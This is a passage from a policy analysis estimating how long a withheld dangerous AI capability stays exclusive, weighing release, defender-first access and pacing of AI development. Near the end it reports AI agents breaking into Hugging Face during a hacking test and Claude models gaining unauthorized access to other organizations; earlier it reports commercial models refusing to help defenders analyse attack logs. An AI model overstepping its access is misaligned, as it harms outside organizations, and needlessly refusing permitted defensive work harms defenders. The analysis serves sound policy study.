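| Base rate | Median | What ended the clock | Resemblance to a withheld AI capability | Weight |
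|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merton's repeated discoveries | 1–10 years | A second discoverer | Low: includes only discoveries that someone repeated | 0 |
| Scooped scientists, at 2–3% a year | 23–34 years | A rival's publication | Low: most projects had few rivals | 0 |
| Major unpatented industrial innovations | 1–3 years | A competitor's copy | Some: rivals were capable, but could often buy the product | 5% |
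| Famous shelved inventions | 11 years | A second maker | Very low: famous because they were unusual | 0 |
| Secrecy orders, at recent rates | 230 years | The government lifting the order | None: a match does not end an order | 0 |
| Classified discoveries | 4 years | Rediscovery by outsiders | Some: truly secret, but few outsiders were looking | 5% |
| Strategic weapons and space technology | 1 year | A second state | Fair: rich rivals racing toward a known goal | 10% |
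| Privately held software exploits | 5.1 years | The flaw becoming public | Low: a rival's match can stay hidden | 0 |
| AI models that developers held back | 5 months | Another developer | High | 80% |
| Open-weight lag, general ability | 4 months | An open-weight release | High, but for general availability | Separate estimate |
| Open-weight lag, hacking | 6.5 months | An open-weight release | High, but for general availability | Separate estimate |

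The median for the shelved inventions includes two that other makers could already produce, which count as zero years. The five-month figure for AI models is the median of four cases: about two months for Mythos Preview, four for o1, six for GPT-2 and seven for GPT-3.

The AI cases deserve most of the weight because they involve the same kind of rivals, with similar training methods and budgets. The other three classes deserve some weight because there are only four AI cases, the Mythos figure uses the loosest standard of a match, and in all four cases the developer announced the model, published details or sold access to it. Including the other classes also allows for a capability that turns out to be harder to copy.

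### A match by another leading laboratory

These medians differ by multiples, so averaging their logarithms makes sense. In months, taking the middle of the industrial range, the weighted average is 0.80 × ln 5 + 0.10 × ln 12 + 0.05 × ln 24 + 0.05 × ln 48, or 1.89. The estimate is e^1.89, about 6.6 months, or 6.5 to the nearest half month. An ordinary weighted average would give 8.8 months, because the four-year class would have more influence on the result.

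The weights are a matter of judgment. The median would be 5 months if all the weight were on the AI cases, and nearly 9 months if their weight were 60 percent and the weight on each of the others were doubled.

If the hazard rate is constant, the share of such capabilities still exclusive after *t* months is 0.5^(*t*/6.5). That is 73 percent after three months, 53 percent after six and 28 percent after twelve.

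A constant hazard allows a match in the first week, which is realistic if a rival already has a similar model in training. If rivals must first build a data center or run a new training program, early matches will be rare. This can be modeled simply by letting the hazard rise in proportion to time. The share still exclusive at time *t* is then 0.5^((*t*/6.5)²), and the median is unchanged.

It's also possible that nobody knows whether the capability is easy or hard to match. Suppose the median time until someone matches it is equally likely to be 3 months or 14 months, and that in either case the chance of a match in the next month stays the same for as long as nobody has matched it.

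| Assumption | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| Early matches rare | 86% | 55% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Easy or hard, equally likely | 68% | 50% | 31% | 15% |

The three assumptions give nearly the same forecast at six months, but very different ones once a capability has stayed exclusive for a year. The chance that it stays exclusive for another three months is then 73 percent under the constant hazard, 26 percent if early matches are rare, and 83 percent if the capability could have been easy or hard to match. The last figure is high because a year without a match is evidence that the capability was hard to match.

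For a hacking or coding skill that comes from general progress, the constant hazard is probably the best of the three for the first few months, because the leading laboratories are close together. The under-1-percent figure for two years is too low for any real case.

### Availability as an open-weight model

The estimate for open-weight models starts from the six-to-seven-month lag that Barry measured in hacking. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview in private for a month and a half, which brings the total to about eight months. Followers who can't train on the withheld model's answers may need another three to five months, for a total of 11 to 13.

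Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in about six months, even though Z.ai had no public version of Mythos Preview to copy. A median of ten months is roughly halfway between those six months and the longer calculation.

| Assumption | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| Early matches rare | 94% | 78% | 37% | 2% |

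The table shows the chance that no open-weight model has the capability yet. The second row is the better guide to the first few months, because a follower that is well behind needs time to train a model before it can release one. In both rows, an open-weight model with the capability is more likely than not to be available within a year.

### What would change the estimates

Scarce computing power would lengthen both estimates, especially the second. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, where the strongest open-weight models come from. If costs fall tenfold a year and computing power grows fivefold a year, the lag formula turns this sevenfold gap into a lag of about six months, close to what Barry measured. The agreement is partly luck, because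 a country's total isn't a measure of what one company can use. If export controls widened the gap to twentyfold, the formula would give about nine months.

A capability that depends on a rare insight could stay exclusive for years, as differential cryptanalysis did. Most AI capabilities so far have come from larger models and better training, but a laboratory that knows its result came from an unusual idea should give more weight to the classified discoveries when estimating how long its lead will last.

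Silence could also lengthen a lead. Kurchatov's Soviet atomic bomb project was still small in May 1945, when he and the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people. After Hiroshima, money and staff were no longer the main limit. A laboratory that says nothing about a capability keeps its rivals from expanding in this way, unless they are already pursuing the same goal for their own reasons, as AI companies usually are.

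If rivals also withheld their models, the first of them would match the holder just as soon, but open-weight models would arrive later because followers would have fewer strong models to learn from. The holder's lead would also look longer than it is.

Theft could shorten both periods. Ord found that key ideas leaked from the American and British bomb programs within about two months to two years, despite wartime security, and he expects other secret projects to do little better. The Soviets still had to build reactors after they got the plans, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only computers to run the model. A 10 percent annual chance of such a theft would lower the median time to a first match only from 6.5 months to 6, while a 50 percent chance would lower it to about 4.2 months.

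AI that speeds up research would also shorten the periods, even if the leader stayed as far ahead in ability. If every laboratory worked one and a half times as fast, a rival would do six and a half months of work in a little over four. The real effect may be smaller, because training runs still take time and the leader can use its withheld model for research while its rivals use weaker ones. These estimates rely on cases from 2019 to 2026, when AI did much less of the research, so they are more likely to be too long than too short.

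## What a delay is worth when the capability is dangerous

A developer that withholds a dangerous AI capability today can expect an open-weight model to match it in roughly ten months. The delay reduces the danger only if it slows people who would do harm, or if defenders use the time to protect what might be attacked. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, with uneven results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, but after five months volunteer maintainers of open-source software had fixed only a few hundred of the more than 26,000 possible flaws found by Anthropic's models.

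### Who has to wait

Withholding a capability delays only people who can't get it another way, and Commey builds a model on this premise. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a large criminal group, may be able to steal the withheld AI model, train their own on its answers, or buy access through a middleman. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteer maintainers, often can't, and casual attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

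In the model, withholding gives adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do. The table uses Commey's assumed rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and treats casual attackers as having no other way to get the capability.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year of withholding | What immediate release would add |
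|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 100 points |

At these rates, release would help ordinary defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it would help casual attackers most. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would instead add 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. The same model may also be more useful for attack than for defense, and Commey stresses that release can be the worse choice even when defenders are the slower group.

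An incident in July 2026 showed how restrictions can delay defenders. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Commey notes that nobody has estimated how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them.

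### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can try to help defenders first by giving a selected group early access and releasing the model more widely later. In Commey's model, this defender-first window works only if the group has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

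μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries if they have unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is 11 percent. Removing the time limit would barely help, because defenders would still have only a one-in-nine chance of finishing before adversaries.

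For AI, a median of ten months until an open-weight match corresponds to a λ of about 0.83 a year, which happens to be close to Commey's assumption. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Average time to deploy protection | Six-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 months | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| 12 months | 33% | 46% | 55% |

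Defenders who need a year would gain more from cutting that to four months than from doubling a six-month window.

The formula assumes that both rates are constant and independent, that a substitute either works fully or not at all, and that the developer keeps to its schedule. It also describes a single typical deployment, although a real program has to protect thousands of different systems. It leaves out failed repairs and leaks from the selected group, both of which would lower the chance of success. But if early matches are rare, a short window would do better than the table suggests.

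Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. The share for controlled access rose to 32 percent when Commey widened the range and fell to 8 percent when Commey narrowed it.

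### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

According to Anthropic, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by May 22, 2026 that they or the model rated as serious. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla made 271 fixes, over ten times as many as it had made in an earlier version of Firefox with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. These companies could check and repair their own code without waiting for anyone else.

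Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where progress was much slower.

| Stage reached by May 22 | Possible serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to patch them. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would understate the typical time, just as averaging only the secrets that have ended understates how long secrets last. If two weeks were typical of all 530 flaws, maintainers should have patched many more than 75.

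Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger again after nearly five months. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings of all severities, but only about one in ten had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Depending on which is right, maintainers had fixed between 8 and 17 percent of what Anthropic had reported to them. By then GLM-5.3's weights were available or about to be, so for most of these flaws the head start had ended, or was about to end, before anyone fixed them.

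Many of the remaining findings may not matter much. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Holding findings back also loses time, and in 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

A patch protects nobody until users install it, and attackers read patches too. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, describes attackers using a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code, the day after the flaw was published in September. Aspen Digital (2026), a policy organization, reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in the US government's catalog of flaws already used in attacks had risen from 32 days to 43. Installing an update also doesn't always remove the risk. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit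 Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the Alpine Linux project upgraded GitLab but stayed exposed because the flaw was in Ruby, the separate software that GitLab runs on.

The first partners were mostly large technology companies. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that this left out many makers of medical devices, industrial control systems and software for regional banks. Mythos might be worse at finding flaws in this unfamiliar software on its own, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic said in its account of the expansion that it planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, which was the slower step.

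In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check reports of flaws and send the most urgent to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on repairs.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In the autumn of 2026, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", and that the additional attacks would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm.

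A few weeks later, programmers were dealing with so many severe flaws at once that people called it "Black October". On October 30 Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert thought that technology companies had been forced to work much harder, but that public infrastructure had not gone down.

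The timing suggests that AI had something to do with the wave of flaws, but it doesn't establish how much. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one of the worst affected twelve years of releases, so AI did not introduce it, though it may have helped someone find it. Some of the crisis came from human mistakes. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a leak forced the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, to schedule emergency repairs for two flaws. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) also lists Linux flaws that someone posted in the wrong group chat. Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that same month, but adds that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI.

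AI's role is clearer in a few other cases. Aspen Digital describes a ransomware attack in July that an AI agent ran from start to finish, rewriting its own failing attack code in 31 seconds. In May, Google stopped an attack that used a previously unknown flaw, and it believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. These attackers may have used other models, so the cases don't show that withholding Mythos had failed.

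Lambert's evidence also comes from a period when defenders had a head start. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Mozilla, Cloudflare and others had spent months repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Attackers with the same model in April would have faced software without those repairs. The lack of a disaster in September is therefore only weak evidence that there would have been none in April. But it counts against the most alarming forecasts, since most of the open-source flaws were still unpatched in September. A burst of published flaws can also be a sign that defenders are finding and repairing them, although the repairs create urgent work for everyone else.

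### Reasons to hold back

Withholding a model delays casual attackers most. Even an open-weight release with safeguards deters some of them, because not everyone will bother to remove the safeguards. Aspen Digital counters that attackers will use open models that are nearly as good, while the restrictions hamper defenders, as they did at Hugging Face. This objection is convincing once such a model exists, but much weaker before then. Giving vetted defenders special access would also reduce the harm to them without opening the model to everyone. Commey suggests that hospitals, utilities and similar organizations arrange such access before an emergency, or keep a tested model on their own computers.

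Withholding also gives people time to patch. After Glasswing, a fair objection is that finding thousands of flaws faster than anyone can repair them only lengthens the queue. This supports using the time for repairs and hiring people to check reports, but it doesn't suggest that maintainers would cope better if attackers had the model too.

A developer that withholds a model can release it later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. When the dangers are uncertain, this is a strong reason to wait. But waiting can also cause permanent losses, such as when a hospital suffers an attack that a better model would have helped it prevent. And if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding leaves that state's abilities unchanged and only weakens its targets. Commey concludes that withholding is then justified only if the casual misuse and permanent damage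 it avoids outweigh what defenders lose.

### Who decides, and who can check

A company that withholds a capability decides who gets protection. Schneier on Security objects that Anthropic alone chose which critical systems would be defended first, although people who had no say would be harmed by its mistakes. A company may also profit from restricting access whether or not this makes anyone safer. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that governments have worked on controlling access while neglecting defenses, and cites a proposed $700 million cut to the US cybersecurity agency.

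The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. Governments can also fund repairs while a developer withholds a model. The worry about power grows the longer the restriction lasts, but a public body could at least take over choosing who gets early access.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's claims about a model they can't use. As of April, Anthropic had not said how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms in its unfiltered output. In May, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it. Garrity's discrepancies give the complaint some basis. But outsiders can test a model without a public release, as Britain's AI Security Institute did while Mythos Preview was still restricted. Regular audits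 with published error rates would answer much of this objection.

### One developer's wait and the world's

Withholding a capability delays public access only until another developer releases an equivalent. If a developer could publish a model's weights in month 2 but waits until month 12, and a rival publishes an equivalent in month 5, the ten-month wait delays public access by only three months.

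The average effect follows from the ten-month median time to an open-weight match. The table is based on the assumptions that the hazard rate is constant and that the developer would otherwise publish the weights on the first day.

| How long the developer waits | Average delay before anyone can download an equivalent |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.9 months |
| 12 months | 8.1 months |
| 24 months | 11.7 months |
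| Forever | 14.4 months |

The second year of waiting delays the capability's availability by only about three and a half more months, because others have probably released something equivalent by then. The developer still gives up as much time as in the first year.

Joint restraint can delay the first release more than one laboratory's refusal can. Suppose three laboratories already have the same capability, and each would release it after an average of a year, at random and independently. The first release comes after four months on average. If one laboratory never releases it, the average rises to six months. If all three double their usual wait, it rises to eight. With ten laboratories, a single refusal would add about four days, and doubling every laboratory's wait would add over a month.

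Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may prefer that everyone slow down but gains by going ahead whatever the others do. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development together.

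Such an agreement would need a way to check that everyone is keeping to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. Anthropic has said that a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and prove that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that the company proposing a slower pace is winning the race.

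### Delaying the training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

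Delaying a training run differs from withholding a capability, because the capability doesn't exist yet. The delay can postpone when anyone has it, including the developer, but only if other developers don't develop it first.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but explains that the effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use whatever the company learns in November and December, so the resulting model need not be six weeks behind.

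A six-week delay would use up three quarters of a two-month lead, which is a real sacrifice for a company even if the rest of the world gains almost no time. The delay may also be worth more than two or three days if it makes the weights harder to steal. Cutting the yearly chance of theft from 50 percent to 10 percent would add nearly two months to the median time that each later capability stays exclusive.

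Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay is real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretense.

Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland disagrees, arguing that reducing them that far would take many years of slower development. He argues that the United States would need an international agreement because its lead over China is much shorter than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's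 own effort to lead also speeds up its rivals.

### Keeping models inside the company

Mills reported a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI in which one proposal is to keep the strongest models within the companies and sell only the models' output, for example in science and mathematics. Some employees would go further and stop training new models.

Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but the model can still do harm itself. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that the main cause was a research model it had never released. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. These incidents show that a company needs to contain a dangerous model as soon as it works, whether or not it plans to sell it. They are not an argument for release, because releasing the models would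 not have made the tests safer.

A company can also use a model to build a more dangerous one before the public has access to the first. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

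The AI Futures Project expects that if developers waited 14 days with each new model throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These delays are longer than the wait because it recurs with each new model, but they stay fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.
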